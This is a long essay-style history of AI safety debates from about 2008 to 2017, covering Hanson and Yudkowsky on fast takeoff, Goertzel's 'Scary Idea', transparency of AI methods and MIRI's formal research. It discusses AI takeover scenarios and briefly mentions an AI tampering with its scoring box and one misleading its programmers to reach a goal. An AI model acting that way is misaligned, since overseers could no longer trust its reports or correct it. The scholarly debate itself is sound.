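After the live debate in 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights about thinking were. He excluded faster chips and code that an AI could modify, because every competing team would have them. Yudkowsky's main evidence for large insights was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, but humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees. Hanson attributed this gap to culture. Language let people pass on discoveries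 more precisely than chimpanzees can, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for the discoveries. Once enough of these conditions were met, knowledge began to accumulate, and chimpanzees could not copy it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of shared machinery. Hanson answered that this might happen because intelligent people have children with each other, or because some chemical resource affects the whole brain. He saw little reason to believe that high scorers have an architectural feature that others lack. The test results were consistent with both explanations, as the history of the species was with both accounts of human success, so this evidence could not settle the dispute.

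In February 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. He argued that nobody has a theory that would let them design a city a hundred times better, because a city works well when thousands of details fit together. He expected minds, like cities, to improve gradually. Yudkowsky said in the live debate that intelligence was more like a car, a single machine designed to do a particular job. The audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided.

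A project could also stay ahead by keeping its insights secret. Hanson thought that secrets usually leak and that rivals have secrets of their own, so a team with thirty insights that others lack may be missing thirty of theirs. Yudkowsky pointed out that the US National Security Agency does keep secrets. He also doubted that AIs could share much of what they learned, since every AGI project had a different design. Even two AIs with the same design might each form a concept of an apple that the other could not use. Hanson expected designs to become more alike, as they had in other industries. He was right about this, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that AI developers have largely settled on one type of neural network.

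Hanson therefore looked for safety mostly outside the AI. In a post on what makes the winner of a competition pull ahead, he listed leaks, shared standards and firms that own parts of each other among the things that reduce the winner's lead, and he advised anyone who feared a single dominant AI to encourage them. He also found it hard to see how a system like Cyc could be very dangerous, however much it knew, if it could only draw conclusions and ask questions.

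Competition may prevent one AI from taking over, but it doesn't make any of the competitors care about people. Yudkowsky raised this in his closing remarks at Jane Street, saying that even if AIs improved together across the whole world, they could leave behind everyone with a biological brain.

### Compact principles or a collection of tricks

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how many ideas it takes to explain a mind. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, researchers connected with the Singularity Institute, examined this question on its own in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010). They asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, or are a collection of solutions to special cases.

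John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had expressed the first view when he said that human-level AI might need 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, in that order. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had expressed the second by describing the mind as a Swiss army knife. Salamon and colleagues argued that which view is right affects six forecasts about AI.

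| Question | If compact principles explain intelligence | If it is a collection of tricks |
|---|---|---|
| How does human-level AI arrive? | Through a conceptual breakthrough | Through more hardware or an accumulation of tricks |
| How much warning is there? | Little | More |
| What does brain research make possible first? | An AI that uses the brain's principles | A detailed copy of a brain |
| Are superhuman AIs much better than people at designing AI? | Yes | Less so |
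| How does AI improve beyond human level? | Perhaps suddenly | Gradually |
| Can people make AI transparent enough to demonstrate its safety? | Perhaps | Probably not |

The last forecast connects the question to explicit structure, because if intelligence is only a collection of tricks, even careful designers may end up with a system too complicated to prove anything about.

Mathematics gives some support to the first view. A program of fewer than 100 lines can learn to predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method, provided it has unlimited data and computing power. This shows that general learning can be simple, but not that a simple method can run on a real computer.

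No method learns well in every possible world, however. Suppose a program sees the binary digits 1, 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next. If every sequence is equally likely, half of the sequences that begin this way continue with 0, so no method beats guessing. A method that succeeds at many different tasks must rely on regularities that those tasks share. Whether intelligence has compact principles therefore depends partly on whether the world's regularities are compact.

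Salamon and colleagues also looked for evidence in evolution. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. If each increase in intelligence required a new trick, adding brain tissue should not help much. They compared intelligence of that kind to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the numbers in the second half. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be extremely hard for evolution to produce once an animal has a nervous system.

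Other evidence was less favourable. People are excellent at seeing and navigating but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that evolution produces specific abilities more easily than general ones. Human communities have gained a great deal from both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and particular ones, such as potato farming. AI had likewise gained from both general methods, such as Bayesian networks, and particular ones, such as Google's method for ranking web pages.

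They concluded that all this "weakly suggest[s]" that intelligence is relatively intelligible, and called the evidence extremely preliminary. Its bearing on safety may be weaker still, because evidence that intelligence has simple principles is not yet evidence that people could understand a finished mind. If a larger brain of the same design is more intelligent, adding hardware to a mediocre design might also work, which is one of the routes they associated with the opposite view. And a compact principle could be a principle of learning, like backpropagation, which leaves the trained network opaque.

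The paper is also in tension with Yudkowsky's 2002 attack on physics envy, since researchers at his own institute were now arguing, cautiously, that intelligence might follow from a few simple principles. The two positions are compatible if one is about how many parts a mind has and the other is about how many principles are needed to explain them. A car has thousands of parts, but an engineer can explain most of them with a few principles. At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky still described the brain as several major systems that cooperate, again using the heart as his example, but he estimated that researchers were only about ten insights away from human-level AI. Some tension remains, because parts that evolution adapted to each other over millions of years may each need their own explanation.

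### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's OpenCog was the kind of project that proponents of the safety argument condemned. The Singularity Institute nevertheless helped pay for its launch in 2008, and Goertzel held the title of director of research there for a time, although he directed only OpenCog. The institute lost interest in the project after a change of leadership. When Goertzel blogged about his work in October 2010, many readers who shared the institute's views told him they hoped it would fail, because they believed it would otherwise kill everyone. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure an AGI was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust.

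Goertzel (2010) answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea, as he defined it, is that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do this but not that it probably would. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject without finding a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself:

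1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift towards values that have little room for people.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it. This is known as a hard takeoff.
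4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless the AGI was provably Friendly at the start.

The first two premises are reasons to believe the fourth, and the conclusion comes from combining the third and fourth. If "fairly likely" means 70% and "highly likely" means 90%, the chance of disaster by this route is

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

This is a terrible risk, but well short of near-certainty. The argument reaches near-certainty only if a takeoff is almost inevitable or there is some other route to disaster.

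Goertzel found the first premise plausible but not convincing. He suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from crushing others. LessWrong readers pointed to psychopaths, who can be intelligent without much empathy. One added that people may have both intelligence and empathy only because they evolved that way, and that nobody was planning to evolve an AGI in the same way.

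Goertzel made a better objection in early 2012, in a written dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director. He argued that nobody was proposing to choose a mind at random. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and goals that looked friendly, and then raise it with care. This makes the first premise nearly irrelevant to his project, but it raises the question of how human-like the architecture must be for a caring upbringing to work. A LessWrong reader had already observed that a hungry tiger can take off its handler's arm even after years of care.

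Goertzel answered the second premise by saying that human values had changed throughout history and seemed fairly robust. A reader thought this missed the main difficulty of getting roughly human values into a machine. Elsewhere in the post, Goertzel called human values nebulous and shifting, and said that people know them largely through practice and empathy. He used this to argue against the possibility of a formal proof, but it is equally a reason to worry about building an AGI without one.

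Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. He expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give researchers time to study weaker systems. One reader described a careful takeoff in which the AGI designs a successor, checks that it has the same values, hands over control and repeats the process. More checking means fewer mistakes but slower progress. If somebody leaks or steals the code, a group that skips the checks can overtake the group that performs them.

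Goertzel said he had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was, and that it would depend on many features of the AGI that people would discover by experimenting with early versions. Another reader answered that programs nearly always contain mistakes in their untested parts, and that nobody can safely test whether a self-improving AGI will refrain from killing everyone. When someone asked whether the AGI could fix its own mistakes, the reply was that it might have a different idea of what counts as a mistake. This is a strong argument for expecting errors, but it doesn't show that most such errors would be fatal.

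Goertzel recommended building artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could use the resulting theory to decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse early AGIs, or use them to hastily build a superhuman one that then did harm of its own accord. He insisted that this worry was different from the Scary Idea, and a reader reasonably asked him what the difference was.

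Some readers agreed with Goertzel. One suggested that if a clear argument for the Scary Idea existed, somebody should be able to post a link to it. Muehlhauser conceded in 2012 that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. So Goertzel was right about the state of the literature. Other readers had replied that even a 1% chance of extinction would justify extreme caution, which may be true but is a different claim. Goertzel recalled that when he challenged Salamon in a class at Rutgers University in 2010, she too moved from saying that such an AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity to saying that it was better to be safe than sorry.

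### What a design could guarantee

By 2012 none of the participants in these disputes claimed to have a design that guaranteed safety, and they disagreed about whether one was possible. Muehlhauser told Wang that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might even be incoherent. He still wanted people to work on it, because problems often look this way before someone finds the key insights and because Friendly AI might be the only way to secure a good future.

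Goertzel doubted proofs of AI safety for three reasons. A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the physical world, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. The proof also needs an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. Finally, he suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a self-modifying AI called GOLEM that he thought might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

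The third doubt, which rested mainly on his experience as a designer, matters most for explicit structure. Yudkowsky had already partly answered it with his chess example, because a designer can know an AGI's aims without predicting its actions. But this answer works only if the part of the design that holds the aims actually controls the actions.

Goertzel doubted that a superintelligent AI would keep a goal as stupid as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, an example he discussed with Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser expected the AI to keep this goal, since changing it would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel replied that consulting explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so a real mind would probably run partly on implicit processes that its stated goals don't govern. These processes would interact with the world and could gradually change the goals.

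Goertzel gave the same answer to Nick Bostrom, who had argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Goertzel was willing to concede this in principle but expected intelligence and goals to depend on each other in practice. He thought, for example, that a superintelligence would probably not remain devoted to calculating the digits of pi, though a LessWrong reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi.

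If Goertzel was right about implicit processes, they are a problem for his own plan too, because a mind that drifts away from a stupid goal might also drift away from a kind one. He offered no rigorous argument that the drift would go in a direction people would like, and he admitted at the end of the dialogue that his confidence in OpenCog was also an intuition.

Wang rejected the idea of a guarantee altogether. In April 2012 he and Muehlhauser exchanged letters that appeared on LessWrong as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). As in his work on NARS, Wang defined intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system derives new goals from its original goals and from beliefs it forms through experience. The new goals can conflict with each other and need not follow logically from the original ones, so the designers cannot assume the original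 goals will always dominate.

Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of pleasing its owners and learns that they like a tidy kitchen. It adopts tidiness as a goal, and after a year of practice it gives tidiness so much weight that it takes away a cup somebody is still using. In the goal system Yudkowsky designed in 2001, tidiness would matter only for its expected effect on the owners, so the robot would leave the cup alone if it knew they wanted it. Wang did not think an intelligent system could keep all the goals it acquires subordinate to its original ones in this way.

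He therefore concluded that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". Designers can't build an AI that is certain to behave well, just as parents can't arrange to have only babies who will never become criminals. They would have to control its experience, especially early on. Even this would not guarantee good behavior, because a well-meaning system can do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. Designers could get certainty by fixing the system's goals, knowledge and resources, but then it would no longer adapt, so it would not be intelligent by Wang's definition.

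Muehlhauser accepted that an AI's intermediate goals would change but argued that an advanced AI would protect its final goals. He gave the example of a superintelligent machine whose only final goal was to finish Super Mario Bros. within 30 minutes. People could be fairly confident that it would do so, he argued, even if they couldn't predict its moves. Muehlhauser's reply assumes that an AI will have a final goal that stays separate from everything it learns, which Wang denied. Whether an AI has such a goal depends on its architecture, so the example can't show that every intelligent system would behave this way. Wang had shown why certainty is impossible, but not why the original design should have only a small influence.

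Muehlhauser and Wang also disagreed about which research should come first. Muehlhauser wanted safety research to speed up and research on AI capabilities to slow down. He thought people could study some safety problems, such as how to work out what humans want, before an AGI existed. Wang believed that nobody could learn how to educate an AGI without first knowing how to build one, and that most of the theory would come from raising "baby AGIs". When Wang said that only more research on all the related topics could make AGI safer, Muehlhauser asked whether the same applied to research on making bird flu deadlier to humans. Wang answered that nobody had enough evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down.

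Several readers responded to Wang's comparison of an AGI with children. One thought he might well be right, but that this made building an AGI look deeply irresponsible, because people are terrible at educating children and an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. Another objected that most children grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. A third asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

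## Transparency by design and the turn to formal theory, 2011–2017

Wang expected an AI to become friendly mainly through education, but its teachers would also need to check what it had learned. Transparency by design, which means building a system from parts that people can inspect, would let them do so. In the 2010s, defenders of this approach had to explain which kinds of system people can understand by inspecting them, and whether those systems would still be understandable if they were large enough for general intelligence.

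### A loan application

The best-known illustration is in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter was in circulation by September 2011, when Pendleton (2011) discussed it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. In the example, a bank uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given anyone's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling. When ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

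It may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network makes its decisions, but an auditor examining a decision tree or a Bayesian network might discover that it penalises people who were born in poor areas or used to live there.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Suppose the bank's algorithm has learned this one:

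1. Do the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income? If yes, reject. If no, go to question 2.
2. Has the applicant ever lived in one of twelve listed districts? If yes, reject. If no, approve.

All ten test applicants pass question 1, so their different results must come from question 2. The auditor then looks at 1,000 earlier applicants who passed question 1, of whom 200 were black and 800 white. If 150 of the black applicants and 80 of the white ones had lived in a listed district, the tree rejected 75% of the black applicants and 10% of the white ones without any information about race. Loan records from before the bank used the tree would show whether people from those districts repaid less often. The two sides may still disagree, but they know the dispute is about whether question 2 is fair.

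In a neural network, the effect of a former address would pass through thousands of weights that also carry information about income, employer and age. An auditor who already suspected that address was a proxy for race could resubmit the ten applications with the addresses swapped and see whether the decisions changed. Without that suspicion, the auditor could still find the proxy by reading the tree.

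The tree's questions came from training rather than from anyone at the bank, so the tree is readable but is not explicit structure in the sense of organisation that designers chose. The bank only had to choose a learning method whose results people can follow.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted more than this from a general AI. Nobody can list every situation a general AI will meet, the way engineers can list the valves that might fail in a nuclear reactor. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that inspectors would have to verify what the AI was trying to do without being able to predict which solution it would find, which is much harder than finding one bad question in a decision tree.

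### Which methods people can read

In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Muehlhauser surveyed the engineering literature and summarised what he called a common view, without claiming that the field agreed on it. On this view, testing an opaque system gives some confidence in it, but engineers can use additional checks on a system they can inspect. Margaret Boden had already asked for "intelligible and explicit" programs in 1977, when she compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

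His survey puts the main methods in roughly this order, with no clear ranking between the last two:

| Method | What an inspector finds |
|---|---|
| Logic-based systems | Statements with precise meanings, usually written by people, which the inspector can check for contradictions |
| Decision trees, linear models and Bayesian networks | Learned contents in a form people can often follow |
| Neural networks | Behaviour scattered across weights that mean little to an observer |
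| Evolved programs | Long code in which irrelevant parts surround the part that does the work |

The methods that predicted best were often among the hardest to interpret. Muehlhauser thought reliability should come before capability when a failure could be catastrophic. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones more transparent. Researchers had already tried early forms of interpretability, such as extracting rules from trained networks and finding the input that most strongly activates a particular unit.

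He thought a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure this would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. Engineers can write the same model of the world in either form, so a method's name may be a poor guide to its transparency. Some of the difference might also come from the software people use to inspect the system. He conceded in a footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) later questioned the same ranking from within machine learning, including the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

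Readers on LessWrong discussed a summary of the survey, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One said transparency is only a means to safety and stops helping once a system is complex enough. Another thought that reading source code can make reviewers careless, because they infer from a variable's name what the code was originally for and don't test what it does now. This reader wanted two teams to build the system separately and test each other's version without seeing the code.

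The reply used the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. Quicksort usually sorts n items in about n log₂ n steps, but a few orderings take about n² steps. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps in the usual case and a trillion in the worst. A tester who tries a thousand random lists will almost certainly see only fast cases, but an attacker who reads the code can construct a slow one and use it to paralyse the system. The example is a good argument for inspecting code, though quicksort is short enough to fit on one page. The last reader in the discussion asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI.

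### Five million lines of code

The question about scale became an objection to the whole ranking. A decision tree with two questions is easy to read, but one that is twenty questions deep can have more than a million endpoints (2²⁰). An auditor can still trace how the larger tree reached any one decision, but may have no easier way to predict how it will treat a new kind of applicant than to run it.

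*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 LessWrong post, applied the renaming test to Bayesian networks. A textbook example has nodes for the season, rain, a sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement. It looks transparent because of the labels, but the calculations don't use them. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, anyone inspecting the network has to work out what each node represents, the same problem researchers face with a unit in a neural network. The post adds that neural networks at least don't have labels that give a false impression of transparency.

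One reader replied that the number of unlabelled parts matters. A model with five is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, but people can't read a model with a trillion parts or one with a quadrillion. In a later discussion, a participant proposed a more realistic comparison between a neural network that classifies images with 100 million weights and a program that does so with five million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. The participant thought the program was only slightly less inscrutable. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about seven working years to read it once.

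Defenders of structured systems answered that game engines and the software that renders animated films are huge, yet teams of people understand them well enough to maintain and extend them. But people wrote those programs with names, documentation and separate modules, whereas an AI that learns about the whole world would have to create most of its contents itself. Defenders also argued that even an unlabelled Bayesian network comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out that procedure inside, and a designer who starts with a Bayesian network has that knowledge from the start. The post's writer partly accepted this argument.

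*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, from 2023, went further and argued that a more readable alternative to deep learning is probably impossible. The exchange supports the narrower conclusion that designers can keep the learning and reasoning procedures readable at any size, but that this doesn't make the learned contents readable. Yudkowsky's 2002 design had the same limit, since he expected programmers to need a way to translate its thoughts.

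### What a proof needs

One LessWrong reader suggested that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about how it behaves. Such proofs cover every case their assumptions allow, not just the cases tried in testing.

Suppose the cup robot's working memory also records who is holding each object. Its designers might prove that no sequence of rules will make the robot take an object from a person whom the memory lists as holding it. The proof would hold in any house and after any series of instructions. But if the camera routine fails to detect a hand, the robot can still take the cup from that person, even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't cover a cup that somebody has put down between sips, unless the designers thought to include that case.

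MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes similar failures in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians believe, but have not proved, is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's formal requirements hadn't covered. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring how much power a computer uses. Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" signature scheme and traced the problem to an error in a four-page proof.

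Muehlhauser, who wrote the piece, expected Friendliness to be even harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. He nevertheless summed up MIRI's position as being that a Friendly AI might work if its builders prove it correct, and certainly won't otherwise. His examples support the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument that no other evidence could be good enough. He also suggested that developers might need proofs only about an AI's top layer of control.

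Later proposals for provable safety also require a correct description of the world. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world.

### From building an AI to describing an ideal one

The Singularity Institute, which had set out to create a Friendly AI, had been renamed MIRI by April 2013, when it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It explained that good research on strategy was hard to buy, and that mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. One draft result, from a workshop with four participants, had drawn a comment from the mathematician Timothy Gowers within hours of appearing online.

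MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* describes the path the institute hoped to follow. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people learn what causes what, Pearl and others turned part of the question into mathematics, and engineers then wrote software that uses it. MIRI wanted to do the same for questions such as how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself.

That question had already produced a precise difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a successor that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the AI would like to prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. Löb's theorem gets in the way. If S is any statement,

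if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S

So if the AI could prove this for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. The chip-style proofs that Yudkowsky had proposed for self-modification therefore needed new mathematics before anyone could implement them. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff studied a toy version of the problem.

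MIRI still held to the idea of a designed architecture. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser answering questions from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky thought the builders of a future AGI would have to design it for safety from the beginning. He had little hope of giving them results that would make their finished AI safe.

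Amodei asked whether MIRI could put a vision system that Google might build, using something like a neural network, inside a Friendly AI if nobody understood exactly how it classified things. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with that, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module only described the world. He worried about learned parts that chose actions, and most of all about parts that controlled self-modification. On this view, engineers could use pieces of an opaque AI in a safe architecture, but they probably couldn't add a safe architecture to a finished opaque AI.

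Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add its results. He also objected that MIRI seemed to trust only theorems. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted statistical guarantees for the cases they covered. But he said an AI that succeeded in 10,000 simulations might still fail in the real world, because the real world is not another draw from the same set of cases.

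Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned the new direction into a research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They said that formally understanding an AI requires a precise account of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why the practical system will solve it. The explanation had to wait for a practical system, but researchers could start on the account of the problem. They therefore studied idealised agents, mathematical descriptions of how an agent would reason and choose with unlimited computing power.

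AIXI is one such description, but the agent it describes is outside the world it reasons about. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for an agent that is part of its world. They also wanted theories of how such an agent should make decisions and reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many other people were already working on it.

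### Diamonds and a computer the size of Jupiter

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015. That summer, he explained in *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) that MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers still could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

Soares gave the example of a Jupiter-sized computer that controls factories and laboratories, and whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. This removes the difficulty of defining human values and any shortage of computing power, but he argued that even then nobody would know how to write the program.

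Brute force is enough for some other tasks. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and outputs a score for each answer. Given enough computing power, a length-limited version of AIXI could learn to score well without ever examining the programs it uses to predict the scores. The method works only if the box is indestructible, because otherwise the best plan may be to open it and change the score.

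No box outputs a score for diamond, so the AI must look inside its own model of the future and count the carbon atoms that are bonded to four others. If the model is an arbitrary program that predicts camera images correctly, it may contain nothing labelled "carbon". Even if the AI finds the atoms, it may later learn that they consist of protons, neutrons and electrons and rebuild its model around those. Its goal must still refer to the same material. Yudkowsky had complained in 2002 about concepts that an AI could not take apart, and Soares was asking for a model of the world that both the AI and its programmers could inspect.

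He compared the state of AI theory to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a supposed chess-playing machine must be a hoax, since no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. He was right about the hoax but wrong about machines. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by working backwards from the end of the game. If V is the value of a position for the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then

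V(position) = the largest value of −V(next position) over all legal moves

No computer can search the whole game this way, but programmers who know the formula know what their shortcuts are supposed to approximate. Soares thought AI researchers lacked several ideas of this kind.

He also explained why testing was not enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. One of the circuits instead used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation without radio waves would never have revealed this solution.

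Soares said the research should be useful whatever architecture the first advanced AIs had, symbolic or not, and that nobody was supposed to run the idealised algorithms. He accepted that the answer to the diamond problem would probably rely heavily on statistics. He kept the earlier arguments' demand for a theory of why a system works, and he still expected a highly reliable AI to need some components that people had built for safety and transparency from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) described the aim as understanding an agent inside its world to the degree that the paper's writers felt they understood AIXI.

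Readers questioned whether this was the right simplification. Jacob Cannell compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine thousands of approximations and judge them by experiment. He thought that assuming unlimited computing power could direct attention to the wrong problems. As an example, another reader argued that an AI with limited resources would never replace all its models with a single true one, so it would keep using models of carbon atoms for some purposes and of smaller particles for others. It would then need to keep those models consistent, a problem AGI developers would have to solve anyway.

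Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said that only complicated rules of thumb would work, and Pearl's methods had proved them wrong. Cannell answered that those methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, whereas neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. Soares asked whether a programmer from the future who knew how to build an AGI would be able to explain how it built its model of the world, or would say that it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time.

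### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of this research, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI without some account of what it was doing that gave them confidence in it. He doubted that MIRI's research would supply the account. He attached rough probabilities to his doubts:

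| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| The research will be applicable to advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| If it matures and people do little other alignment research, it will significantly help them build safe AI | About 20% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising | About 75% |
| If it matures, it will significantly help, given the other research people are likely to do | About 10% |

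Dewey could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought the programme should have attracted more AI researchers if it was good basic research on AI. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers from the programme, and most of the reviews were unenthusiastic. He acknowledged that this evidence was imperfect, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, even though he believed that work was a significant advance.

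Dewey preferred an alternative that came largely from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. It would not need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague one is enough to guess that people don't want it to kill them. Dewey made this conditional on developers becoming confident that the AI had learned to reason that way. If the AI is a neural network, developers again face the problem of finding out what it has learned.

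Soares replied that he did not expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about early decisions that look small but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought developers who lacked a theory would have to make many such decisions by guesswork.

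Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. MIRI's side replied that its research problems did not correspond to particular failures, but that a better theory of reasoning should help with many failures, such as an AI that misleads its programmers because their mistaken beliefs help it reach its goal. This is a reasonable defence of basic research, but it makes the programme's progress towards safety hard for an outsider to measure.

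Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because few others would do this work and he might be wrong. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations, and noted that MIRI had added a machine-learning agenda that May. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

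MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that a main reason for the grant was a very positive review of "logical induction". Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, such as the statement that a distant digit of pi is a 7. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher, so the review was good evidence that MIRI could produce strong theory. But it did not resolve Dewey's doubt about whether such theory would apply to the AI systems people would build.

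## How the success of trained networks changed the assessment, 2015–2026

Dewey had doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the AI systems people went on to build. By 2015 it was becoming clearer that those systems would be neural networks, which had taken the lead on most of the field's main tests, including image recognition, speech recognition and Atari games, using simple learning procedures on fast graphics processors. Jacob Cannell, who argued with Soares about idealised agents that summer, thought the networks' success was also evidence about the brain.

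### One learning machine or many modules

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) compared two theories of the mind. Evolved modularity, the theory behind Cosmides and Tooby's comparison of the mind to a Swiss army knife, holds that genes specify a separate program for each problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. The universal learning hypothesis holds that genes specify a general learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that people learn almost everything else. Cannell thought LessWrong's founding essays had relied heavily on evolved modularity. Yudkowsky's 2002 design also fits that theory, since programmers were supposed to design the sensory machinery that evolution had given people.

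Cannell's main evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans from 2011 showed that they mostly use regions that normally handle vision to do this. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a module for echolocation.

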